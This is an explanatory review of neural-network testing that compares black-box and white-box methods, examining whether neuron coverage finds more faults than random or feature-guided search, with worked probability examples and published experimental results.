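# Black-box and white-box testing of neural networks: does internal coverage find more faults?

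## Black-box access, white-box access and the case for coverage

Neural networks are programs whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers test them much as they test any program, by running them on chosen inputs and checking the answers. Black-box testing uses the inputs, and sometimes the outputs, but nothing from inside the network under test. White-box testing also uses internal quantities, such as the responses of individual units or the weights that connect them.

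Coverage is a white-box practice in which the tester records which of a network's units have responded to the tests so far, then looks for tests that make the rest respond. Engineers borrowed it from ordinary software testing, where programmers had long done much the same with lines of code. The idea reached neural networks in 2017, when the testing tool DeepXplore introduced a measure called neuron coverage. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) gathered 89 papers on the approach in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*. Since about 2019, researchers have disputed whether coverage finds faults that black-box testing would miss. Access to a network's internals could still help testers in other ways, even if coverage turned out to be useless.

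### Activations, failures, faults and oracles

A network computes a function. An image classifier, for instance, takes the brightness values of an image's pixels and returns one score for each category, such as "cat" or "stop sign". The calculation runs through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, keeps a positive sum as it is and turns a negative one into zero. For a whole layer this reads

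a_l = max(0, W_l · a_(l−1) + b_l)

where a_(l−1) is the list of numbers from the layer before, W_l holds the weights and b_l the constants.

The number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. If a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and the constant 0.2, incoming numbers of 1 and 0.3 give a sum of 0.4, which is also the activation. Incoming numbers of 0.2 and 0.9 give a sum of −0.6, so the activation is zero. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021), which documents the testing tool DeepConcolic, counts a ReLU neuron as activated when its output is positive. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Other versions set the threshold above zero.

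A final step usually converts the last layer's scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These are the output confidences, and the category with the highest confidence is the output label. A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input or a weight changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights. A tester can use them to find the small change to an image that would push the output furthest from the correct answer, and so produce an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly so that the network's correct answer becomes wrong.

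A failure is one input on which the network gives a wrong output. A fault is an underlying weakness that causes many similar failures. In ordinary software a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and fix them so that the failures stop, but a network has no such lines. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore estimate the number of faults by clustering. They group misclassified inputs that have similar image features and similar wrong outputs, and count each group as one fault.

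Counting clusters of similar failures as faults, instead of counting every failure, can reverse a comparison between test sets. Suppose test set A produces forty failures, all on photographs of snow-covered stop signs, while test set B produces ten unrelated failures. By this count B finds ten faults and A finds one, and an engineer repairing the network would probably learn more from B. The number of clusters is still only an estimate of the number of faults, because similar failures can have different causes.

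Testing also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether an output is right. A few lines of code can check that a sorting program has sorted a list. For photographs, a person usually supplies the correct label, and Guo and colleagues describe collecting such labels as costly and labour-intensive. Some testers instead check whether several networks agree, which avoids manual labelling but fails when the networks share a mistake. Labels, queries to the network and computing time may each be limited, and a method that uses less of one can use much more of another.

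### What a tester may see

Testers can have different levels of access to a neural network. At the lowest level, they have only candidate inputs and do not run the network. Higher levels add output labels, then output confidences, then activations, and finally gradients and the weights needed to compute them. A tester who has the weights can also compute the labels, confidences and activations. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, notes that access to weights is strictly stronger than access to output probabilities, because the probabilities can always be computed from the weights.

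Access to training data does not always correspond to these levels of access to the model. A tester may have a published model's weights but not its training data, or may have the public dataset that a company used to train a model without releasing the weights.

Papers define the levels of access differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) define grey-box access, which falls between black-box and white-box, as access to limited internal information such as output probabilities or some activations. They put training data, source code and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also use three levels and treat information about the training data as a separate dimension. *AI Forensics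 Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, defines grey-box access as access to logs, prompts and records of tool use, but not to model internals, and counts training data as white-box.

| What the tester has | What it allows | Where the audit literature puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | Picking a varied test set before running anything | Below black-box |
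| Output labels | Counting failures; searching for inputs that change the label | Black-box |
| Output confidences | Ranking inputs by how uncertain the output is | Grey-box for Casper and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues |
| Activations | Measuring neuron coverage | Grey-box if partial, white-box if complete |
| Weights and gradients | Computing the most damaging small change to an input | White-box |
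| Training data | Comparing test inputs with those the network was fitted to | A separate category for Casper and colleagues; white-box in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* |

If the only two labels are black-box and white-box, the natural division is between a network's outputs and its internal activity. Output confidences then count as black-box evidence, although an auditor might call them grey-box.

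The distinction between black-box and white-box access is less clear for methods that use a second network. Aghababaeyan and colleagues wanted a measure that works without running the network under test, because a tester may face a proprietary model or a very large pool of unlabelled images. Their preferred measure, geometric diversity, scores how varied a set of images is. It describes the images using activations from deep inside a second network, VGG-16, which other researchers had trained on the ImageNet collection of over 14 million labelled pictures. The method is therefore black-box with respect to the network under test but white-box with respect to VGG-16. Input domain coverage also uses a second network to turn inputs into features, and then checks which combinations of features the tests include. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues,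 2026) describes it as a black-box measure.

Some white-box methods also have a hidden requirement, which is access to the training data. Several coverage criteria that *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) reviews, among others, need each neuron's normal range of values, which testers usually estimate by running the training data through the network. Surprise coverage compares a test input's activations with those that the training inputs produced. A tester who has the weights but not the data cannot compute either type of coverage as designed. So when black-box and white-box methods perform differently in an experiment, part of the difference may come from an extra network or dataset rather than from access to the tested network's internals.

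The distinction matters in practice because white-box access is often hard to get. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models often have only black-box access, and have days to work when they might want weeks. Developers worry about leaks of proprietary information. If coverage finds no additional faults, it gives evaluators no reason to ask for white-box access, though other uses of a model's internals might justify asking.

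### The reasoning behind code coverage

Programmers cannot test every possible input, so they need another way to judge whether their tests are thorough enough. Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that at least one test runs, and branch coverage is the equivalent measure for decision points. For the most critical flight software, the aviation standard DO-178B requires a stricter variant based on the separate conditions inside each decision. Coverage is appealing because tests cannot find bugs in code they never execute, as Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) observe in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*.

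That argument gives testers a reason to worry about low coverage but not a reason to trust high coverage, because a test can run a faulty line and still get the right answer. To justify trusting high coverage, testers assume that inputs exercising the same part of a program either all pass or all fail. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a group of inputs with this property homogeneous. If every group is homogeneous, one test per group is enough to show whether all the inputs in that group pass.

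Hamlet and Taylor also explained why testers cannot count on groups being perfectly homogeneous. Such groups exist in principle for any program, but showing that one has found them amounts to proving what the program does on every input, which would make testing unnecessary. Other groups may mix failing and passing inputs, so one passing test is weak evidence that the rest of its group will pass.

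The assumption looks even weaker for neural networks. Aghababaeyan and colleagues object that neuron coverage does not fully exercise the logic hidden in a network's weights, that adversarial examples break homogeneity, and that more varied inputs do not necessarily raise coverage. Neuron coverage also differs from code coverage because code in a branch that no test enters has not run, whereas every neuron in a standard feed-forward network runs on every input, and an "uncovered" neuron is one whose output has stayed low. The analogy holds in part for ReLU neurons, because a neuron whose output has never risen above zero has contributed nothing to the next layer, so its outgoing weights have never affected an answer.

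Testers use coverage in three ways, and Guo and colleagues organise their survey around them. The first is to judge an existing test set. Coverage can then serve as a stopping rule, which is one meaning of a test adequacy criterion in *Test Coverage and Adequacy* (1997), a survey of ordinary software testing. The second is to guide the generation of new tests. The tester alters a few seed inputs, keeps the altered versions that raise coverage, alters those in turn, and stops at a chosen coverage level or when the computing time runs out. Third, coverage can help to choose tests from a large unlabelled pool. The tester picks the inputs that add most to coverage and has only those labelled.

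The three uses require different properties of a measure. Kim and colleagues argue that a proper coverage criterion must never fall when a test is added, give the same value whatever the order of the tests, and have a known maximum, because otherwise testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. Neuron coverage meets all three conditions, because a neuron that has crossed the threshold stays covered and the score cannot exceed 100%. Yet Kim and colleagues grant that a measure without a maximum could still guide a test generator, which only has to detect whether the score rises.

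The evidence for a measure must also match how the measure is used. A measure might help a generator find failures but still be a poor way to judge finished test sets. Hamlet and Taylor stress that tests chosen to provoke failures do not resemble everyday operation, so their failure rate cannot be used to estimate how often the program will fail in service.

### Dividing the inputs into cells

All three uses assume that a tester who spreads tests over different kinds of input will probably find more faults than one who picks tests at random. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, examined when this is true. The inputs that exercise each item on a coverage criterion's list form a cell, and the tester draws some tests from every cell.

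Suppose that a share p of all inputs fail, and that a tester draws n tests at random, with every input equally likely each time and repeats allowed. One test misses the failures with probability 1 − p, and all n tests miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. Random testing therefore finds at least one failure with probability

P_random = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Now divide the inputs into k cells that do not overlap. Let p_i be the share of failing inputs in cell i, and n_i the number of tests that the tester draws there. The same reasoning, applied cell by cell, gives

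P_cells = 1 − (1 − p_1)^(n_1) × (1 − p_2)^(n_2) × … × (1 − p_k)^(n_k).

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) sets out both formulas and requires the n_i to add up to n, so that neither tester has more tests than the other.

A tester has 10,000 inputs, of which 100 fail, and a budget of 100 tests. Random testing finds at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63. If the tester instead divides the inputs into a cell of 200 and a cell of 9,800 and runs 50 tests in each, this probability depends entirely on how many of the failures fall in each cell. The last column of the table shows the results for a more cautious tester, who allots tests in proportion to cell size.

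| Where the 100 failures lie | Failure rate, small cell | Failure rate, large cell | 100 random tests | 50 tests in each cell | 2 tests in the small cell, 98 in the large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small cell | 50% | 0% | 0.63 | nearly 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 in the small cell, 90 in the large | 5% | 0.92% | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| 2 in the small cell, 98 in the large | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
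| All in the large cell | 0% | 1.02% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

If every failure is in the small cell, each of the fifty tests there has an even chance of failing, so at least one almost certainly will. If both cells fail at 1%, the division changes nothing, because a test from either cell is as likely to fail as a test drawn from anywhere. If every failure is in the large cell, half the tests go to the small cell, where there are none to find.

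Chen, Tse and Yu interpret such results by finding the overall failure rate that would have made random testing equally successful. That rate is about 29% when all the failures are in the small cell and about 0.5%, or about half the actual rate, when they are all in the large cell.

Coverage thus helps only if its cells separate failing inputs from passing ones, though the separation can be imperfect. With ten failures in the small cell, 95% of the inputs there still pass, but the probability of finding a failure rises from 0.63 to 0.95. For coverage to help, the small cell must hold more than its proportional share of the failures, which is two in this example, and the tester must sample it heavily.

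Hamlet and Taylor reached much the same view by simulation. They generated programs with different numbers of cells and different patterns of failure. In one family of models, taken from earlier work, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as testing cell by cell. In one case from that earlier work, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over 25 cells. Making the cells more homogeneous helped only modestly. The advantage of testing cell by cell came from extra sampling in regions where failures were likely. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that this "calls into question the basis of most testing methods based on coverage", which assume homogeneity and do not account for failure rates.

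A tester can avoid doing worse than random testing. Weyuker and Jeng proved that equal-sized cells with equal numbers of tests never do worse, wherever the failures lie. Chen, Tse and Yu report a more general result, that allotting tests in proportion to cell size is never worse than random testing and that no other rule guarantees this for every program. The last column of the table suggests that avoiding the possible loss also removes most of the possible gain. In experiments on published programs with planted errors, the most refined version of the proportional rule improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average.

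Coverage criteria call for at least one test from every cell, however small, so they do not usually follow the proportional rule. They push the tester towards rare behaviour, which assumes that rare behaviour fails more often than common behaviour. This is plausible for a neural network, since a rare internal state may well mean an input unlike most of the training data, but it depends on where failures lie, which the formulas cannot determine.

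The model also simplifies in ways that matter for networks. Its cells do not overlap, whereas a single image activates many neurons at once and so belongs to many cells. Hamlet and Taylor note that treating each combination of cells as its own cell removes the overlap. However, a hundred neurons that are either on or off allow 2^100 combinations, and any test set can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Drawing with replacement is also unrealistic, but it hardly matters for random testing here. Without repeats, the example's 0.634 becomes 0.636.

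### Code coverage at a fixed number of tests

The case for coverage is strongest in ordinary software, so results there give some idea of whether higher coverage finds more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests, a thousand at each of several sizes from 3 tests to 3,000. They scored the suites by mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small changes to a program, each producing a faulty copy called a mutant. A suite's score is the share of mutants it detects.

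Across suites of all sizes, coverage and the mutant score rose together, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 (1 means the suites rank in the same order on both measures). But bigger suites score higher on both. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of equal size, the correlation fell in every program, typically to a low or moderate level. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, depending on suite size, and from at least 0.80 to essentially zero for Joda Time. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding neglected parts of a program but should not be used as a target.

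Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to building test suites by drawing a fixed number of tests at random, because no developer works that way and because fixing the size limits how strong a correlation can look. One of their examples is a real fault that 23 of 6,068 available tests detect. A random suite containing a tenth of the tests catches it 91% of the time, and when nearly every suite succeeds, even a perfect measure of quality could reach a correlation of only about 0.56. This ceiling applies to studies that record only whether a suite detects one particular fault. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of mutants detected, so the ceiling cannot explain their low figures, but the objection to unrealistic suites still applies to their study.

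Chen, Gopinath and colleagues then ran a comparison closer to a tester's real choice. For each of 231 real faults in Java programs, they built up test sets one test at a time, keeping a randomly drawn test only if it covered something the earlier tests had not. They repeated this 100 times per fault and compared the results with random selections of the same size. On average, choosing by coverage detected faults more often than choosing at random, and did at least as well as choosing by mutants, until the tests had covered everything they could. Coverage could not guide selection beyond that point, and the best results came from starting with coverage and then switching to mutants.

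The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they examined different uses of code coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that, among randomly assembled test suites of equal size, coverage often predicts little about how good a suite is. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues found that picking tests by coverage works better than picking them without regard to coverage. Code coverage therefore seems more useful for choosing tests than for scoring suites. Whether this also holds for neuron coverage needs to be tested, since a neuron is a much less natural unit of behaviour than a statement in a program.

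### Coverage as an increment

A test set with high coverage will usually find faults, and so will nearly any large test set. A count of the faults that a coverage-guided method found is therefore weak evidence for coverage. The useful quantity is a difference at the same budget B:

gain(B) = faults found with coverage − faults found without it.

The probability formulas count testing as successful if it finds at least one failure, which is too coarse a measure for a network that fails on one image in fifty. Leung, Tse and colleagues, in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, proposed counting the expected number of distinct failures instead. For networks, it makes sense to go further and count distinct faults. Coverage is usually compared with random selection, but a tester with only black-box access can also look for varied inputs or for inputs on which the output confidence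 is low. Coverage-guided testing has to outperform these methods to justify white-box access.

The testing budget has to include the time spent measuring coverage. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues warn that the number of tests is a poor measure of computing effort, since one test may run a handful of instructions and another millions. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* raises a related problem: a more thorough analysis makes each test more effective but takes time that a simpler method could use to run more tests. Suppose that recording activations doubles the time per test. In the example above, the tester with coverage can then run only 50 tests in the time it takes to run 100 random ones, and she finds as many failures only if her cells raise the effective failure rate from 1% to about 2%. If human labels are the scarce resource, the extra computing time hardly matters, and the same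 method may be well worth using.

The gain can be negative. With fifty tests in each cell, the change in the probability of finding a failure ranged from +0.37 to −0.23, depending only on where the failures lay.

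## Black-box search guided by image features

A tester who can only query a network still has to decide which inputs to try, and changing an image's pixels at random is a slow way to find failures. In *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) used a standard computer-vision algorithm to find the parts of an image that stand out, then searched those parts for the smallest change that makes the network's answer wrong. The search needs only the output label for each altered image, not the network's weights, gradients or activations.

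### Turning an image into a map of likely targets

The computer-vision algorithm is the scale-invariant feature transform, or SIFT, which David Lowe developed around 2000. SIFT blurs an image by increasing amounts and marks each point that is lighter or darker than all its neighbours in the same blurred copy and in the copies blurred slightly more and slightly less. It then halves the image's size and repeats these steps. Each marked point, called a keypoint, has a position, a size and a response strength, which reflects how persistently the point stands out across blurs and sizes. Typically, a lit lamp in a dark casing would produce a strong keypoint and a clear sky would produce none.

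Keypoints alone cover only a small part of an image. Wicker and colleagues therefore spread each one into a Gaussian, a bell-shaped probability distribution over the surrounding pixels, centred on the keypoint and as wide as its size. Each Gaussian has a weight equal to its keypoint's share of the total response strength:

φ_i = r_i / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_k)

where r_i is the response strength of keypoint i. Together the weighted Gaussians form a Gaussian mixture. To draw a pixel from it, the program picks a keypoint with probability φ_i and then a pixel from that keypoint's Gaussian.

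Suppose an image has two keypoints with response strengths 3 and 1. The first receives 75% of the draws. If its size is 4 pixels, about two-thirds of those draws land within 4 columns of its centre. Every pixel has some chance of being selected, so the search can in principle reach all of them.

The mixture helps only if the features that SIFT detects also matter to the network. Wicker and colleagues thought it unwise to assume that they always do, so they used the mixture as a starting point and revised it during the search.

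### The game and the tree search

Wicker and colleagues set up the search as a game in which two players take turns. Player I picks a keypoint. Player II picks one or more pixels and makes them brighter or darker by a fixed step τ. Play continues from the altered image until the network gives the wrong label that the tester is looking for, or until the image is further from the original than a set limit d. The reward is the inverse of the distance between the final image and the original:

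R = 1 / distance(original, altered).

If distance means the number of changed pixels, an adversarial example with 4 changes earns 0.25 and one with 10 changes earns 0.1.

Player II can cooperate with player I, work against it, or draw pixels at random from the mixture. In the experiments player II cooperated, so the game amounted to a single search in which each step involved choosing where to make a change and what to change there.

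There are far too many possible sequences to try them all, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which is also used in programs that play board games. The root of the tree is the original image, and each branch is one further change. The search repeats four steps.

1. Selection. Starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest value of r̄_j + √(2 ln n / n_j), where r̄_j is the branch's average reward so far, n_j is the number of visits to it and n is the number of visits to its parent.
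2. Expansion. On reaching an image with no branches yet, the program adds the images that one more change can produce.
3. Simulation. From each new image, it makes random changes, drawn from the mixture, until the game ends.
4. Back-propagation. It adds the reward to the record of every image on the path back to the root, and raises their visit counts by one.

The formula in the first step balances branches that have done well against branches that the program has hardly tried. For example, if a parent has 20 visits, a branch with 15 visits and an average reward of 0.2 scores 0.83, while a branch with 5 visits and an average reward of 0.1 scores 1.19, so the program tries the second next. After a set time, the program commits to the first change with the best average reward and continues from there. A tester can stop the program at any point and keep the best adversarial example so far.

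### What a complete search would prove

A failed search usually proves little, because the adversarial example may be somewhere the program did not look. Wicker and colleagues gave conditions under which a failed search would prove that no adversarial example exists within distance d.

The first condition is that the network is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its confidences cannot change faster than some fixed rate. If that rate, the Lipschitz constant, is ħ, then moving an image by a distance x changes a confidence by at most ħx. Image classifiers with bounded inputs generally satisfy this. The second condition concerns the minimum confidence gap ℓ, the smallest change in confidence that accompanies a change of label. The step must be small enough that

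τ ≤ 2ℓ / ħ.

Two images with different labels differ in confidence by at least ℓ, so they must be at least ℓ/ħ apart. The search visits images on a grid with spacing τ, where τ/2 is no more than ℓ/ħ. If every image in the region is within τ/2 of a grid image, an adversarial example between grid images would have a misclassified grid image next to it. A complete search of the grid that finds no misclassified image therefore shows that the region contains none. For example, with a gap ℓ of 0.1 and a constant ħ of 5, the spacing could be at most 0.04, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

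No one can complete such a search for a realistic image. Wicker and colleagues estimate that the game has roughly 50000^100 states, or about 10^470, for images of the size used in ImageNet. For the much smaller images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, they estimate about 1000^20, or 10^60, which would take about 10^51 seconds to search at a billion states per second. Smaller steps make the search even larger, because the program needs more of them to cover the same distance.

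The published step is also too large. The theorem measures distance by adding up the changes to all the numbers that make up an image. An image in the middle of a grid cell differs from its nearest grid image by τ/2 in each of the n numbers, so it is nτ/2 away, not τ/2. A follow-up by Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, includes the missing factor of n. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, and the step in the example shrinks from 0.04 to about 0.00005. Ordinary image files store brightness in much larger steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so trying every possible image would take no more work than searching the grid.

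A tester also cannot establish the two constants by querying the network. The steepest change in confidence among the queried images is only a lower limit on ħ, because a steeper one may lie between them. Wicker and colleagues suggested estimating ℓ from the training and test images, but the smallest gap in a sample is only an upper limit on the true minimum. Underestimating ħ or overestimating ℓ makes the step too large, which invalidates the proof. If pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, ℓ has no positive minimum, because two images on either side of a decision boundary can have almost identical confidences.

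Wu and colleagues solved the problem with ℓ by using the margin between the highest confidence and the others at each grid image, which a tester can get by querying the network. They still assumed a known Lipschitz constant, and noted that some tools for bounding it need the network's architecture and weights. The search is therefore black-box, but the proof is black-box only if the developer supplies a constant that the tester has reason to trust.

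For one MNIST image, they found an adversarial example at a straight-line distance of 2.84 from the original but could prove the image safe only up to 0.012. The nearest adversarial example could be anywhere between those distances, so practice is still far from a complete proof.

Proof is more feasible when distance is the number of changed pixels, a measure that Wu and colleagues' guarantee does not cover. In *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) checked each pixel, then every pair, then every set of three, again assuming Lipschitz continuity. For digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, the average distance to a misclassification was about 2.1 pixels. The work grows quickly, because a 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, about 307,000 pairs and about 80 million sets of three.

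### Results against gradient-based attacks

In their experiments, Wicker and colleagues set the chosen pixels to their highest or lowest value instead of using the small steps that the guarantee requires. The score was the number of changes. They ran the program on 1,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and 1,000 from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), with a limit of one minute per image.

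Wicker and colleagues compared their results with two white-box attacks. JSMA uses gradients to map how strongly each pixel affects the output, then changes the most influential pixels first. CW, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, uses gradients to minimise the change while keeping the answer wrong. Wicker and colleagues copied the figures for both attacks from Carlini and Wagner's paper. Wu and colleagues later ran all these tools and two newer ones, their own DeepGame and L0-TRE from Ruan and colleagues, on the same networks.

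| Method | Guidance | MNIST, original | CIFAR-10, original | MNIST, re-run | CIFAR-10, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-guided search | SIFT and outputs | 14.1 | 9 | 27.96 | 9.19 |
| CW | Gradients | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| JSMA | Gradients | 17 to 20 | 20 to 25 | 33.86 | 19.61 |
| L0-TRE | Outputs | not included | not included | 10.85 | 2.62 |
| DeepGame | Measured effect of each pixel | not included | not included | 6.11 | 2.86 |

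All figures are average numbers of changes, so lower is better, but the original CIFAR-10 column mixes two units. The CW figure counts pixels, while the others count dimensions, which are the separate red, green and blue values of each pixel. Changing one pixel can change up to three dimensions, so the CW figure corresponds to between 5.8 and 17.4 dimensions. The black-box search's 9 falls inside that range, so the original comparison cannot show which method did better on CIFAR-10. MNIST images are grey and have one dimension per pixel, so the two units are equivalent, and CW clearly did better.

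The re-run counted pixels for every tool. CW needed far fewer changes on both collections than the feature-guided search, which still did better than JSMA. The lack of gradients does not fully explain the gap with CW, because L0-TRE also uses only the network's outputs, yet it needed fewer changes than CW on CIFAR-10 and took 0.25 seconds per image against CW's 15.61. L0-TRE measures the effect of each pixel by running a large batch of altered images through the network at once, then combines the most damaging changes. This works well on a tester's own hardware but would be less attractive if the network's owner charged for or limited queries.

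Wicker and colleagues also tested a network that had won a public competition to classify traffic lights in dashboard-camera images, with an accuracy above 90%. Changing an average of 4.85 of an image's 37,632 dimensions altered the network's answer, and the search took 0.303 seconds per image. They then tried to make the network answer "green" on 500 images that it had not classified as green, and succeeded on all of them by changing an average of 3.23 dimensions. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence. They acknowledged that such cases are somewhat artificial, since a real car would also rely on other sensors.

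These results show how easily a few pixels could mislead the networks of the time, but they give little evidence of how many faults each network had. The 500 failures might all come from one fault, such as sensitivity to isolated bright pixels. The search also tries only small changes to existing images, so it would miss a network's failures in fog if the starting images were all taken on clear days.

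The experiments also compare black-box search with gradient-based methods, not coverage-guided ones. Ruan and colleagues adapted L0-TRE to raise neuron coverage, and it reached 98.95% on MNIST, against 81% to 83% for DeepXplore, the tool that introduced the measure. But that comparison measured only the coverage each tool achieved, not the number of faults it found.

### From pixels to generated images

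Later black-box tools mostly moved away from changing individual pixels. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) argues that pixel changes can produce images a system would never meet, so fixing the resulting failures may not make the system more reliable. The paper's tool, DeepJanus, represents a handwritten digit by the curves that make up its strokes, and a road by the points along its centre line. It bends these shapes to find pairs of similar inputs where the system handles one correctly and fails on the other. It also rewards pairs that differ from those already found, so that the search does not keep producing similar ones.

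For a well-trained lane-keeping system, almost all the failures were on unrealistic roads that broke highway design guidelines. A poorly trained system also failed on many valid roads. A raw failure count would combine failures on both kinds of road. The drawback of feature-guided search is that someone has to build a suitable description of the inputs, which is easier for roads and digits than for ordinary photographs.

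More recent tools use generative networks to learn such a description from examples. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, a tool that uses a second network to compress an image into a short code. It moves the code at most halfway towards that of an image from another class, then turns the result back into an image. Beyond halfway, the new images increasingly resembled the second image. LATTE makes each new image in one step, whereas Mimicry, an earlier black-box tool, refines each image through repeated queries.

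Duan and colleagues compared LATTE with two other black-box tools on 100 starting images, with a budget of 10,000 generated images for each. On one MNIST network, LATTE found 2,982 failures, Mimicry found 2,451 and SINVAD found 322. LATTE took 8.7 seconds, compared with 38.3 for Mimicry and 11.8 for SINVAD. LATTE's images also stayed closer to the originals, as measured by a separate image-recognition network.

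A second experiment counted the images on which two networks disagreed. For a set of clothing images, LATTE found 4,726 disagreements in 10,000 images, while CIT4DNN, which spreads its tests over combinations of learned image features, found 2,696. This fits the earlier arithmetic of partition testing, in which concentrating tests where failures are common matters more than spreading them evenly. But the tools also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of concentrating tests.

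The failure counts also call for caution. In the first experiment, a failure is any generated image whose label differs from that of the starting image. Duan and colleagues accept that such a change is not necessarily an error. An 8 that has moved halfway towards a 9 may now look like a 9, so the new label would be right. The generated images are close to the originals on average, but a particular image may still have changed enough for this to happen. Only a person or another reliable oracle could determine how many of the 2,982 failures were real.

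*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, a tool for finding which features of an image cause a network to fail. Detect uses an image generator with separate controls for visible attributes such as lighting, eyebrows or glasses. It changes one control at a time and records how the tested network's score changes. A model that processes both images and text then classifies the attribute as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If a network that detects glasses changes its answer when only the eyebrows change, this is closer to finding a fault than a single failing image would be, because the same weakness could affect many faces. However, the controls are not perfectly separate, so changing one attribute sometimes slightly alters another.

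Detect can work with or without access to the network's internals. With gradients, it can estimate the effect of every control in one backward pass through the network and the generator. Without them, it changes each control slightly and measures the difference in the output score, which takes about one query per control. The generator can have thousands of controls, so internal access can save many queries even if the tool doesn't use coverage.

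Duan, Che and Yang make a similar case for white-box guidance in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026). Their tool, BayesWarp, uses the network's internals to find the parts of an image that most affect the network's answer, much as Wicker and colleagues used SIFT, and then searches those parts using output confidences. They argue that black-box tools need many queries because they lack this guidance, and that coverage-guided tools waste effort on neurons irrelevant to the decision. They report finding more failures, and more varied ones, than other white-box tools with the same number of changes. This result supports their choice of guidance over coverage, but it does not show how many queries a good black-box tool would need.

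Counting distinct faults remains difficult even with more realistic images. LATTE measures variety by counting the different wrong labels that each starting image produces, which is at most nine for a digit. If snow and glare both made a network mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, this method would count one kind of failure, but an engineer would find two faults to repair. The count can also be too high, when a single weakness leads to several wrong labels.

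## Black-box measures of how varied a test set is

A tester can also measure how varied the inputs are before running the network under test. Some measures score how far apart the images in a set are. Others divide the possible images into cells and count how many cells the set reaches.

### Geometric diversity

Pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, because a slight shift changes most of a photograph's pixel values but hardly changes what the photograph shows. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore compare 512 features per image. These features are activations from a late layer of VGG-16 and tend to reflect shapes and colours.

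To calculate geometric diversity (GD), the tester puts the features in a matrix V, with one row per image and one column per feature. She rescales each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1, which stops features with large values from dominating. The score is

GD = det(V V^T)

where V^T is V with its rows and columns swapped. The determinant, det, equals the squared volume of the shape whose edges are the rows of V. For two images the shape is a parallelogram, and "volume" means area.

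Suppose each image has only two features. The feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) form a square of area 1, so GD is 1. For images with features (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), V V^T has the rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.82), and GD is 1 × 0.82 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.01. These vectors form an almost flat parallelogram because the two images have nearly the same features.

The determinant can become too large for a computer to store when a set has hundreds of images, so Aghababaeyan and colleagues use its logarithm. The natural logarithms in the example are 0 and about −4.6, so the ranking of the two sets stays the same.

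Two identical images flatten the shape completely, so GD is zero and its logarithm is undefined unless the tester deletes duplicates first. GD is also zero whenever a set has more images than features, just as three arrows drawn on a sheet of paper cannot enclose a volume. With 512 features, any set of more than 512 images scores zero. For larger sets, Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest taking features from the deepest layer of VGG-16 that has enough of them.

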